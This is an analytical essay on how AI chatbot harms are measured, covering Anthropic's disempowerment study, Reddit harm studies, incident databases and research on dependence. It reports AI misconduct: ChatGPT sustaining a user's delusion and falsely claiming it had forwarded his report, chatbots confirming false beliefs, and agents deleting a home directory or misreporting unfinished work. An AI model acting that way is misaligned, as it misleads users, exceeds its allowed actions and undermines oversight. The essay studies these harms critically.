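Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published a more detailed study than OpenAI's, on a different kind of risk. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could leave people "disempowered", meaning that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

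They took 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed those with almost no relevance, such as purely technical work. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three dimensions. On beliefs, for example, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counted as mild, validating a questionable belief as moderate, and confirming a delusion as severe. Opus also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely, including emotional attachment to Claude and dependence on it.

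These ratings measure the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues compare it to a patient's relationship with a doctor, who controls access to medicines and shapes how patients understand their health. This power lets the doctor do harm, but whether that happens depends on how the doctor uses it. Similarly, a transcript can show that someone asked Claude whether to leave their partner and that Claude told them to, but it seldom shows whether they left or whether leaving was the right decision.

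Anthropic reports severe potential for false beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The rates were about 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Potential was at least moderate on some dimension in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software. Software made up about 40% of the conversations. If programmers used Claude more, the overall rate would fall even if Claude gave everyone else the same advice.

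When a conversation had at least moderate potential for harm, Opus 4.5 also checked it for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of all conversations, users seemed to have acted on a false belief that Claude had confirmed, for instance by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users seemed to have sent a message that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it.

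Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. That is plausible, but false alarms would inflate the figures. Checking only the suspicious conversations helps limit false alarms, because the rater isn't looking for something as rare as one case in 2,000. About 7,200 conversations had at least moderate potential for false beliefs, and roughly one in ten of those showed signs of actual harm. But these conversations were also the most likely to contain things that could be mistaken for actual harm.

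The researchers compared the model's ratings with human ones, and more than 95% were within one level. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since two people choosing levels at random would pass it 62.5% of the time. A moderate conversation that the model rated severe would also pass. Moderate potential for false beliefs was about five times as common as severe, so if the model wrongly rated one moderate conversation in 20 as severe, those mistakes would make up roughly a quarter of the severe cases. One category, meant to find users who treated Claude as an authority over them, had a more obvious problem. Its second most common type was users who had Claude call them "Master", which is the reverse. Sharma and colleagues say their results give a broad picture and should not be read as precise rates.

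Anthropic found severe emotional attachment in about 1 in 1,200 conversations, or 0.08%. OpenAI found heightened attachment in 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These figures can't show which chatbot's users are more attached, because the companies used different definitions and denominators. Anthropic's figure also can't show how many people are affected, because its study treated each conversation separately and one person may have had dozens.

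The researchers then looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. The share with at least moderate potential for disempowerment rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

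Sharma and colleagues do not conclude that the new models caused the rise. It took several months, whereas a change caused by the release alone should have been more sudden. Different people may have started using Claude or rating it, and existing users may have become more comfortable confiding in it. Better models could even have caused the rise by making fewer mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 people rate a conversation each month, including 300 who complain about a failed task and 20 who have had a disempowering conversation. If the complaints fall to 100, only 800 ratings remain, and the same 20 make up 2.5% of them instead of 2%.

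A shift towards personal subjects explains at most part of the rise, because the rate also went up within the riskiest subjects. Anthropic could test whether changes in the models contributed by sending the same user messages to the old and new versions, as Aral and colleagues sent the same queries to Google twice. If the new versions confirmed more delusions, changes in the models would explain at least part of the rise. But a fixed set of messages can't show how real users would have responded to the new replies, which matters because most of the patterns involving false beliefs got worse as the conversation went on.

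### Who can check the figures?

Sharma and colleagues published the instructions they gave to the rating models, so another company could apply them to its own chatbot. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's rates without access to the conversations. Two of the paper's four authors work outside Anthropic, which provides some outside access but doesn't let a critic repeat the analysis.

Users can give researchers their own logs. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), by a former OpenAI researcher, analyses more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, who gave his permission. For nearly a month, ChatGPT had encouraged Brooks's belief that the fate of the world depended on him. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. When Brooks tried to report what had happened, ChatGPT falsely told him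 that it was passing the conversation to OpenAI for review. A company's count of complaints may therefore miss people who wrongly believe they have complained.

Adler's analysis covers a whole episode, while Anthropic's researchers could see only single conversations. But one log can't show how common such episodes are, and collecting more wouldn't necessarily help, because people who donate their logs may be unusually angry at the company or unusually comfortable with what they told the chatbot. Even a random sample would have to be very large, since at a rate of 0.15%, 10,000 donors would include about 15 people at risk in any given week. However, researchers can interview donors, or ask a clinician to assess them, to find out what the signs in a transcript mean.

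Outsiders can also test a company's detection system with conversations they write themselves. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, did this after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026 that is supposed to alert parents to dangerous chats. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent received an alert. Overall, the test triggered two parent alerts across 450 prompts, according to Tech Times UK (*ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026).

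OpenAI disputes the findings. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), the company said the alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, and most of the tests may have ended by then. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced an alert.

The testers knew which conversations should have raised an alarm, so they could measure something close to recall, which nobody can do from a company's published rates. But one alert could cover many prompts from the same account, so two alerts in 450 prompts doesn't mean a recall of 0.4%. The system that alerts parents may also be stricter than the one OpenAI uses for its estimates. The test can't measure specificity, which would require very many ordinary conversations.

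The most direct check would be to give independent researchers access to the company's data, and the strongest objection is privacy. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) used leaked documents to show that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of the prompts contained sensitive personal information. Many users would presumably object to academics reading their prompts too. Anthropic's researchers avoided this problem by having a model group and summarize the conversations, so that nobody read an individual user's chat. But this meant they couldn't fully check the model's work, and during development they noticed that the summaries were not always faithful to the transcripts.

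As a compromise, researchers could write the analysis, have the company run it, and receive only the totals. They would still depend on the company to tell them about product changes, such as Meta's emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm in 2020.

Human reviewers inside a company can read chats, but there are far too many to read them all. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up. With 800 million users, a system with the 90% recall and 99.9% specificity assumed above would flag nearly 1.9 million people a week. If each reviewer could assess 500 of them a week, OpenAI would need about 3,800 reviewers, and more than two-fifths of the cases they assessed would be false alarms. Estimating the share of users at risk takes far fewer reviewers, because they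 only have to read a random sample of flagged and unflagged cases.

Even when a flag reaches a person, it may not be clear what to do. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that a small team reviews conversations in which users seem to be planning to hurt others and can refer them to the police, but that the company does not refer cases of self-harm, to respect users' privacy. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, about a dozen employees discussed in 2025 whether to alert police to a user who had described gun violence, management decided against it, and months later she became the prime suspect in a school shooting. The decision looks terrible in hindsight, but it had to be made without knowing how the case would end, and most people who describe violence to a chatbot will never commit any.

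Companies also have reasons not to look closely for harm. After a study with MIT's Media Lab, OpenAI's safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. According to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the suggestion stalled for months until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected. Even if these criticisms were fair, OpenAI had the data to run a larger study.

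User ratings won't necessarily lead companies to make their chatbots safer, because users rate some of the most harmful conversations highly. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment got more thumbs up than average. Ratings were lower when users seemed to regret something they had done on Claude's advice, but people who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations highly.

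Publishing a rate is risky for a company. PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* reports that a group of American states began investigating possible harm to ChatGPT's users in 2026, a few days after OpenAI filed to sell shares to the public. A company under investigation might reasonably worry that a high figure will be used against it, while a rival that has never searched its logs has no figure to explain. OpenAI and Anthropic deserve some credit for publishing theirs. But a company that wants a lower number can get one by narrowing its definition or raising the threshold for a flag, and outsiders without access to the conversations would struggle to tell this from a real improvement.

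## Can public posts give early warning of new harms?

Outsiders can't search a company's chat logs, but they can read what people post in public. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, October 2026) used a language model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, to sort 18 months of Reddit posts into kinds of harm from AI. Most of the researchers work at Google. They wanted to find new harms faster than expert panels and incident databases do. The study is good at finding what people complain about, but much less reliable for judging how common those problems are or whether they are increasing.

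### Sorting 5.7 million Reddit posts

Rowe and colleagues began with 90 Reddit communities where people discuss problems with AI, and labelled 124 posts by hand to help write the model's instructions. They then ran the model on a sample of posts from every active community in May and June 2026. They picked the 1,000 communities with the highest share of posts about AI harm, refined the instructions on 310 more posts, and collected posts from those communities back to January 2025, leaving out comments and posts of fewer than 50 words. They ran the model on 5,754,505 posts and kept the 574,761 it selected, about 10%.

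Next, the model summarised each post it had kept and listed the problems mentioned, such as "API token leaks". It merged similar phrases until about 43,000 remained, grouped the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories, and sorted the posts into these. The computing cost about $3,500, so even a small charity could afford to repeat the analysis.

The study defines harm broadly enough to include distress about what AI might do in future. It classes 45% of the posts as "user frustration", such as complaints about slow replies and subscription prices. Rowe and colleagues accept that many of these complaints are a low priority for policymakers. Some of the more serious subcategories are much smaller, with 24,336 posts about lost jobs and livelihoods, 19,100 about addiction or over-reliance, and 5,393 about severe mental health crises.

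### How many posts did the filter miss?

Two researchers checked 50 posts that the model had kept and 50 that it had rejected. They report a precision of 0.70, meaning that 35 of the 50 kept posts were really about AI harm. The reported recall of 0.97 implies that one of the 50 rejected posts was also about AI harm (35 ÷ 36 = 0.97). These counts match the reported accuracy of 84% (35 + 49 correct out of 100).

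But half of this sample consisted of kept posts, whereas in the full dataset the model rejected nine posts for every one it kept. The single miss therefore represents far more posts than any of the 35 correct decisions does. Scaling up the paper's own numbers gives a different recall:

| | Kept by the model | Rejected by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the full dataset | 574,761 | 5,179,744 |
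| Share about AI harm in the sample | 35 of 50 (70%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| Estimated posts about AI harm | 402,000 | 104,000 |

The model found about 402,000 of an estimated 506,000 relevant posts, a recall of 0.79. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on one miss among the 50 rejected posts that the researchers checked. The 95% confidence interval for that miss rate is 0.05% to 10.6%, so the model could have missed between 2,600 and 550,000 posts, and its recall could be between 0.42 and 0.99. If the researchers had checked 1,000 rejected posts and found 20 misses, the range for recall would have been about 0.72 to 0.86.

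The filter may not miss posts at random. If it did, missing a fifth of them would hardly matter for noticing a new harm. Rowe and colleagues wanted high recall to keep unusual descriptions of harm, but a filter is probably most likely to miss these, because the first people to experience a harm won't have a standard name for it.

The false alarms matter more for counting. If 30% of the kept posts weren't about AI harm, about 172,000 were false alarms. Rowe and colleagues relied on the later sorting into categories to remove them, but they list only about 22,000 posts under "Other". When they checked the categories of 60 posts, every post had at least one correct label, which would be very unlikely if many of the sorted posts fitted no category. The sorting may have removed the false alarms, but more likely a label such as "user frustration" can be correct for a post that isn't about AI harm,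 in which case most of the false alarms are still in the totals.

### Agents, workplaces and lost companions

Rowe and colleagues describe three trends. The first is that posts about the privacy and security of AI agents rose steeply in early 2026, as companies released agents that could act on a user's computer. One user came back to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. Others wrote that an agent had repeatedly told them a system was working when the agent had never set it up. Rowe and colleagues note that users worried about what agents could do and also about whether they could tell what an agent had done.

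The second is a gradual rise in the share of posts about exaggerated claims for AI. In many of these, employees describe managers who order them to use AI without understanding its limits, or colleagues who leave them to correct its output. These posts mostly describe extra work, though they could easily be mistaken for evidence about job losses.

The third is grief over AI companions that a company has changed or withdrawn, which accounts for 8,477 posts, or 1.5% of the total. These posts came in bursts, the largest in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, and in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. Smaller bursts followed Character.AI's restrictions on under-18s in October 2025 and its removal of older models in spring 2026. This grief is about a loss that may be permanent, unlike the distress people post about during a companion outage.

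### Choosing communities by how they ended up

The number of harm posts in the dataset rises throughout the 18 months, which Rowe and colleagues attribute to growing use and awareness of AI and a matching rise in the harms that users describe. Their list of computing costs allows a rough estimate of the increase, because it includes an earlier run on 326,745 posts from 12 months. If those months were January to December 2025, the average rose 52%, from about 27,000 posts a month in 2025 to about 41,000 in the first half of 2026.

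Some of this rise could come from how the researchers chose the communities. They picked those with the highest share of harm posts at the end of the period and then looked back. Suppose there are 2,000 communities of equal size. At any time, half of them are going through a bad patch, when 20% of posts are about AI harm, and the other half are quiet, with 5%. The overall share is always 12.5%. An analyst who picks the top 1,000 in May and June 2026 gets the ones in a bad patch, with a share of 20%. But in January 2025 only about half of those communities were in a bad patch, so their average share was about 12.5%. The analyst sees the share of harm posts rise by 60%, although it hasn't changed on Reddit as a whole. If bad patches start and end gradually, the false rise will be gradual too.

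New and closed communities add to the problem. A community that started in March 2026 could qualify but would have no posts from 2025. One that was full of complaints in early 2025 and then closed could not qualify. The researchers' source also takes account of posts that users delete. If it does so by removing them, older months will have lost more posts because people have had longer to delete them.

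Rowe and colleagues don't discuss any of this as a possible cause of the growth. Their limitations section covers Reddit's young, male and American user base and the biases of language models. They chart each subject both as a raw count and as a share of all harm posts, and using shares would correct for the selection if it inflated every subject equally. But a community devoted to an agent released in 2026 was far more likely to be selected than one devoted to a product that people stopped using in 2025, so the share of posts about agents would still rise.

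The bursts of grief are the most convincing of the three trends. Choosing communities by their activity in mid-2026 can't create a spike in one week of August 2025, and the spike coincides with a known event. The rise in posts about agents has some outside support. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public archive of harmful events, also describes a "pronounced cluster" of agent incidents in its roundup for February to April. The slow rise in workplace complaints is the least convincing, because choosing communities this way tends to produce a slow rise.

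Choosing communities by their activity in January 2025 would leave out new communities and tend to produce a false decline. Analysts could instead choose communities afresh each month by the same rule, so that selection inflates each month's figures about equally. The cleanest method is to draw a random sample of posts from all of Reddit each month. At the prices Rowe and colleagues paid, filtering 100,000 posts a month for 18 months would cost about $820.

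A random sample would contain few posts about any one kind of harm. If 0.5% of Reddit posts were about AI harm, the sample would contain 500 of them a month, and only seven or eight would be about lost companions if those made up the same 1.5%. The filter would also need to improve. On the figures above, it wrongly kept about 3% of the posts that weren't about AI harm. At that rate it would produce over 3,000 false alarms a month, though it would probably make fewer mistakes in communities that never mention AI. A sensible compromise would be to use the random sample to measure the overall trend and the chosen communities to look for new kinds of harm.

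### What incident databases count

The main alternative to reading posts is to collect reports of particular events. The AI Incident Database has done this since 2020. Members of the public submit reports, and editors decide which describe an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out five requirements for an incident: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or a near miss, and adequate evidence. To judge the causal role, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They normally exclude routine outages, general criticism and claims about large numbers of people that can't be traced to particular events.

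These rules exclude much of what Rowe and colleagues found. Editors prefer official documents and independent reporting, and rank first-hand social media posts last, for use when there is no other direct evidence. A lawsuit over one user's death could count as an incident, but a thousand people posting that they miss a chatbot probably would not.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and more automated collection. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the cases come from a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day. Language models sort clusters of articles into incidents (AI led to harm), hazards (AI could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated events. The hazards can be quite speculative, such as an entry dated 1 December 2026 warning that advanced AI could cause a global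 collapse in asset prices.

| | Reddit study | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a case enters | Someone posts in one of 1,000 communities | Someone submits a report | A news outlet covers it |
| Who decides | A language model | Human editors | Language models |
| What counts as one case | A post | An event, however many reports describe it | A cluster of news articles |
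| What tends to be missing | Harms people don't notice or don't post about | Harms with no specific event or good source | Harms that journalists don't cover |

Even within one collection, it can be unclear what counts as one incident. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* and found that some kinds of incident are inherently ambiguous to index. For example, a campaign of fake videos could be one incident or dozens. Under the database's current guide, editors can record both the campaign and a notable event within it. The OECD monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. Later articles are likely to appear as a separate event, so a scandal that stays in the news can be counted several times.

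Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a consistent and sharp increase in both collections. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and the OECD monitor reached a monthly peak of 435 in January 2026. The OECD monitor added more incidents in that month than the other database did in a year, mostly because their methods differ.

A higher count doesn't mean that AI is causing more harm per use. The count in the first database grew by 55%, so if people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, incidents per use fell by 22%. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to use incident counts to compare safety rates unless they have a defensible measure of exposure to divide by. They add that the database probably overrepresents wealthy countries, prominent companies and events reported in English.

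The OECD does have one denominator for its incident counts, the number of AI events in the news. According to the OECD's site, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, while *AI incidents analysis and trends*, a 2026 conference talk about the monitor, describes the share as stable. Both descriptions are hard to reconcile with a simple account of AI becoming more dangerous, but the share is not a rate of harm, because it also depends on how much journalists write about everything else in AI.

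OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) tracks the share of coverage that each of 14 themes receives, so a surge of reports about deepfakes would lower the share for privacy. A surge of posts about agents could likewise make grief look less common in the shares that Rowe and colleagues chart.

### Harms that expert lists leave out

Despite these problems with counting, posts can still reveal a harm that nobody was looking for. Rowe and colleagues compared their Reddit categories with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a list of risks that researchers compiled from earlier frameworks. Of the repository's 24 kinds of risk, the categories fully covered 13, partly covered eight and missed three: the concentration of power, environmental harm and the welfare of AI systems. Reddit users did discuss these three subjects, but too rarely for them to get a category.

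The Reddit categories also covered harms that the MIT list doesn't separate out, such as grief over discontinued AI companions and the burden of adopting AI at work too early. Another was unfair treatment of gig workers by the software that sets their pay and assigns their jobs. This category had 34,023 posts, compared with 5,546 for discrimination by race, sex or age. That doesn't show that unfair treatment of gig workers is six times as common, because the sample included communities for delivery drivers and data labellers. But the posts do give people designing surveys of AI harms a reason to ask about pay algorithms.

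The details of a post are often more useful than its category. Experts could easily predict that people would worry about privacy, but they might not have predicted the person who had confided intrusive thoughts to a chatbot, deleted the account, and was terrified that the chats would leak or that the police would see them. Posts like this suggest specific remedies, in this case a clear explanation of what happens to deleted conversations.

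The study isn't quite as free of expert influence as its "bottom-up" label suggests. The researchers didn't show the model any existing list of harms when it built the categories, but it may have learned such lists in training. One category is named "Algorithmic Discrimination and Demographic Disparity", a phrase few Reddit users would choose. Readers also can't check the posts' original wording, because Rowe and colleagues paraphrased the quotations and plan to release only summaries, to protect the people who wrote the posts.

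People can post only about harms they notice. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 Americans scenarios in which a fictional chatbot went wrong in different ways. Most were aware of failures visible in its output, such as invented facts, but they were often unaware of failures that began earlier, such as a developer's misuse of data. Someone rejected by an AI hiring tool may not know that one was used, and someone who believes a chatbot's false claim won't post that it misled them.

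### Did posts come first?

In at least two cases, users posted about a problem before the company responded. On 8 July 2025, shortly after an update relaxed the safety filters on xAI's chatbot Grok, users began sharing screenshots of it praising Hitler and producing antisemitic abuse. The screenshots spread within hours. xAI then removed the content, temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text and acknowledged the problem, according to Stanford HAI.

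The other case is the withdrawal of GPT-4o in August 2025. Users posted about losing it, and OpenAI brought it back for a time after the backlash. The posts showed how strongly some users felt about a change the company had made itself. Rowe and colleagues say the effect was visible in their data within days.

Both harms were sudden, easy to see and closely tied to something a company had just done. Such harms are the easiest to detect from posts, but also the easiest for journalists to notice. The OECD monitor processes news one to four days after an event, so posts can give much earlier warning than the monitor only when journalists are slow to notice a harm. The growth in emotional engagement on the ChatGPT forum from October 2024 might be a better example of a long lead, but researchers found that growth only in retrospect.

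Rowe and colleagues also had hindsight. They ran their analysis on a version of the model from August 2026 and built their categories from all 18 months of posts. An analyst in August 2025 would not have had a category called "grief from AI companion discontinuation" and would have had to recognise that a few hundred unhappy posts were about something new rather than another unpopular update.

Two successes also don't show how often a surge of posts is a false alarm. Reddit users complain about nearly every major update, and most complaints don't lead anyone to discover a serious harm. Rowe and colleagues leave open whether users' anxieties are a reliable early sign of harm. To find out, someone would have to fix the method in advance, run it on new posts every week, record the date of each alarm, and check a year later how many alarms were real and how many harms had appeared without an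 alarm.

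## Can traces measure dependence on AI?

Posts can show that people miss a chatbot, but people also miss things they don't depend on. To measure dependence, an analyst needs a definition that separates it from fondness and habit. Under a workable definition, a dependent user has lost some control over how much they use the chatbot, feels distress when they can't use it, and neglects other things because of it.

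*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured these signs with two questionnaires. The first measured emotional dependence, which covered distress at being separated from the chatbot and the feeling of needing it. The second measured problematic use, which covered excessive and compulsive use that damages people's health or social lives. Someone can score high on one and low on the other. For example, a widower who talks to an AI companion for 20 minutes before bed might be distraught to lose it, even though his work and friendships are unaffected.

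In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) analysed posts from two Reddit forums, including r/ChatbotAddiction. About 15% of the posts they sorted were mainly about addiction or dependency, and 13% were about relapse and recovery. These figures can't show how common dependence is, because people join r/ChatbotAddiction to discuss it. But the accounts of relapse are useful evidence about individuals, because someone who has tried to stop and failed has lost some control. A usage log would show only a gap followed by a return, which a holiday could also explain.

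### Why time spent is a weak proxy

Logs and app trackers record time spent much more easily than any of these signs, but time is an unreliable measure of dependence. A programmer who uses a chatbot for six hours a day may be glad to stop on Friday, while the widower's 20 minutes would not stand out in the data.

Average usage doesn't show whether a few people use AI heavily. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) used web-traffic data to study 110 companion platforms. People who used mixed-purpose companions, such as Character.AI, visited on average about 16 times a month for six minutes at a time, or roughly three minutes a day. That daily average would be the same if one user in 50 spent two hours a day there and the other 49 spent less than a minute. The data also cover mostly websites, so they miss much of what people do in mobile apps.

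OpenAI can link people's use to their survey answers. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) compared randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. The two groups gave similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and slightly more upset by changes in its voice or personality, but only a minority of either group reported these feelings. Users chose whether to answer, so the most dependent could be over- or under-represented.

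Most researchers have no logs, so they have to ask people how much they use a service. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, combined 66 comparisons of what people reported with what their devices or accounts recorded. The correlation was 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.42), so self-reports accounted for only about 14% of the variation in logged use. Of 49 self-reported averages, only three were within 5% of the logged average, while 23 were too high and 23 too low, so there is no simple correction.

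Questionnaires about problematic use correlated even more weakly with logged use, at 0.25 (0.20 to 0.29). Either the questionnaires are poor, or problematic use and amount of use are different things. Parry and colleagues lean towards the second explanation.

Nearly all these comparisons were about phones and social media, but people seem to misjudge their use of chatbots too. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) studied donated chat logs and found that only 12 of 52 people correctly named what they used AI for most often. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people underestimate how often they will use AI for a task.

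Random errors in self-reports make a real relationship look weaker. If logged use had a correlation of 0.30 with loneliness, self-reported use would have one of only about 0.11 (0.30 × 0.38). Errors that depend on mood are a worse problem, and Parry and colleagues cite a study in which people's accuracy varied with their well-being. If lonely people overestimate their use more than others do, a survey could show a link between use and loneliness that isn't in the logs.

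### What an outage can show

The roughly 1,000 posts that appeared in an hour during the CharacterAI outage came from at most 0.04% of the forum's 2.5 million members. The share who are dependent could be higher, because most members rarely post. Suppose 200 of the posters described real withdrawal. If they were 5% of the dependent members, the forum had 4,000 dependent members, or 0.16% of the total. If they were only 0.5%, it had 40,000, or 1.6%.

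An outage gives better evidence of whether losing access to a chatbot causes distress than of how many people it distresses. People usually write about needing a chatbot when they already feel bad, which makes it hard to tell whether the chatbot affects their mood. But users' moods don't cause outages, so if posts about anxiety jump within minutes of one, the outage almost certainly caused the jump. Outages may be more likely at busy times, when more people are around to post, but that could hardly explain a thirtyfold surge, and comparing the same hour on other days would account for it.

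The outage caused the posting, though, and some people post only because they had set aside the evening for chatting and now have nothing to do. Customers of a bank or an online game also complain when it stops working. An analyst could use outages of such services for comparison, and count only the posts that describe withdrawal or neglected duties. AISI found large numbers of such posts during CharacterAI's outages, but its report doesn't give their share of the total or compare them with posts about another kind of service.

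### When a company changes a companion

A permanent change is a stronger test of attachment than an outage. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied two such changes. In February 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was reportedly colder. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the researchers classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Among posts expressing the loss of an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

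A small group can greatly change such percentages. If a forum has 130 negative posts and 870 others, 80 people who each add five negative posts would raise the negative share from 13% to about 38%.

Posters may also have had a reason to describe their feelings in strong terms. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes how thousands of users posted petitions and testimonials within hours of losing GPT-4o. They were trying to change OpenAI's mind, and for a time they succeeded. Replika's subscribers had lost something they were paying for, which may explain some of their anger.

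Two events could also be unusual. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes a study of 30 disruptions to AI companions. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feelings on Reddit rose immediately after them. With that many events, coincidence is unlikely to explain the rise. But De Freitas himself expects people who post to react more strongly than the average user.

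Users' attachment to AI companions is not much in doubt. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that active Replika users felt closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend. De Freitas doesn't regard this as a problem in itself, because attachment can make people feel secure and supported. Grief at losing a companion is a form of withdrawal distress, but it doesn't show that the user had lost control or was neglecting anything.

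### Why heavy users are lonelier

In surveys, people who use chatbots heavily often have worse mental health. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25. Among those who had used AI, 22% of people at elevated risk of psychosis used it several times a day, compared with 10% of those at low risk. But people who had never tried AI had about the same average risk score as people who had. A single survey can't show whether heavy use makes symptoms worse or people turn to AI more as their symptoms get worse.

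Suppose that 300 people in a group of 1,000 are lonely, for reasons unrelated to AI. Half of the lonely people use a chatbot heavily, compared with a fifth of the other 700. Then 52% of the 290 heavy users are lonely, compared with 21% of the 710 light users, even though the chatbot has had no effect on anyone's loneliness. Even if the chatbot then helped 20 of the lonely heavy users stop being lonely, 45% of the heavy users would still be lonely, more than twice the share among light users.

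Surveying the same people twice lets an analyst allow for how lonely they were at the start. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) used this design and reports that sustained AI companionship predicted lower well-being through less contact with people. But a divorce between the two surveys could reduce someone's human contact, make them unhappy and lead them to a companion app. The study also measured human contact crudely, using one question with six possible answers. Someone who went from nearly three hours a day with others to just over two would have given the same answer both times.

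### Two randomised experiments

Fang and colleagues, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Loneliness fell slightly on average, but every group used a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't rule out other causes of the drop, such as the season.

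Participants who talked for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers allowed for their starting scores. Relative to how much people's scores varied, talking time was linked three to four times as strongly to dependence as to loneliness. But participants chose how long to talk, so these results have much the same weakness as the surveys.

The comparison between voice and text is also hard to interpret, even though the researchers assigned people to each at random. For the same amount of daily use, the two voice groups scored 0.07 and 0.11 points lower than the text group on the five-point dependence scale. But the voice groups used the chatbot for longer (5.6 and 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text), so adjusting for time compares an ordinary voice user with an unusually keen text user, who might have become more dependent anyway.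 The results also may not apply to people who talk to a chatbot for hours, because participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants. They randomly assigned participants to stop for either 14 days or one day, and blocked 36 AI services in their browsers. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks.

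| Outcome | Difference between groups, in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Loneliness two weeks later | −0.16 | 0.016 |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |

Calculated from the p-value, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in loneliness during the study is roughly 0.01 to 0.19, so the true reduction could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on mood or general well-being. Some participants wrote that they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked AI, which is a plausible reason for feeling less lonely.

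This is good evidence that even practical use of AI can make people a little lonelier, but the study needs repeating. Participants knew which group they were in, which could have affected their answers. The researchers had planned the sample to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the one they found, and significant effects in studies with low statistical power tend to be overestimates. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group, although the estimates were similar after the researchers adjusted for this. OpenAI helped to fund the payments to participants, which makes a result unfavourable to the company more convincing.

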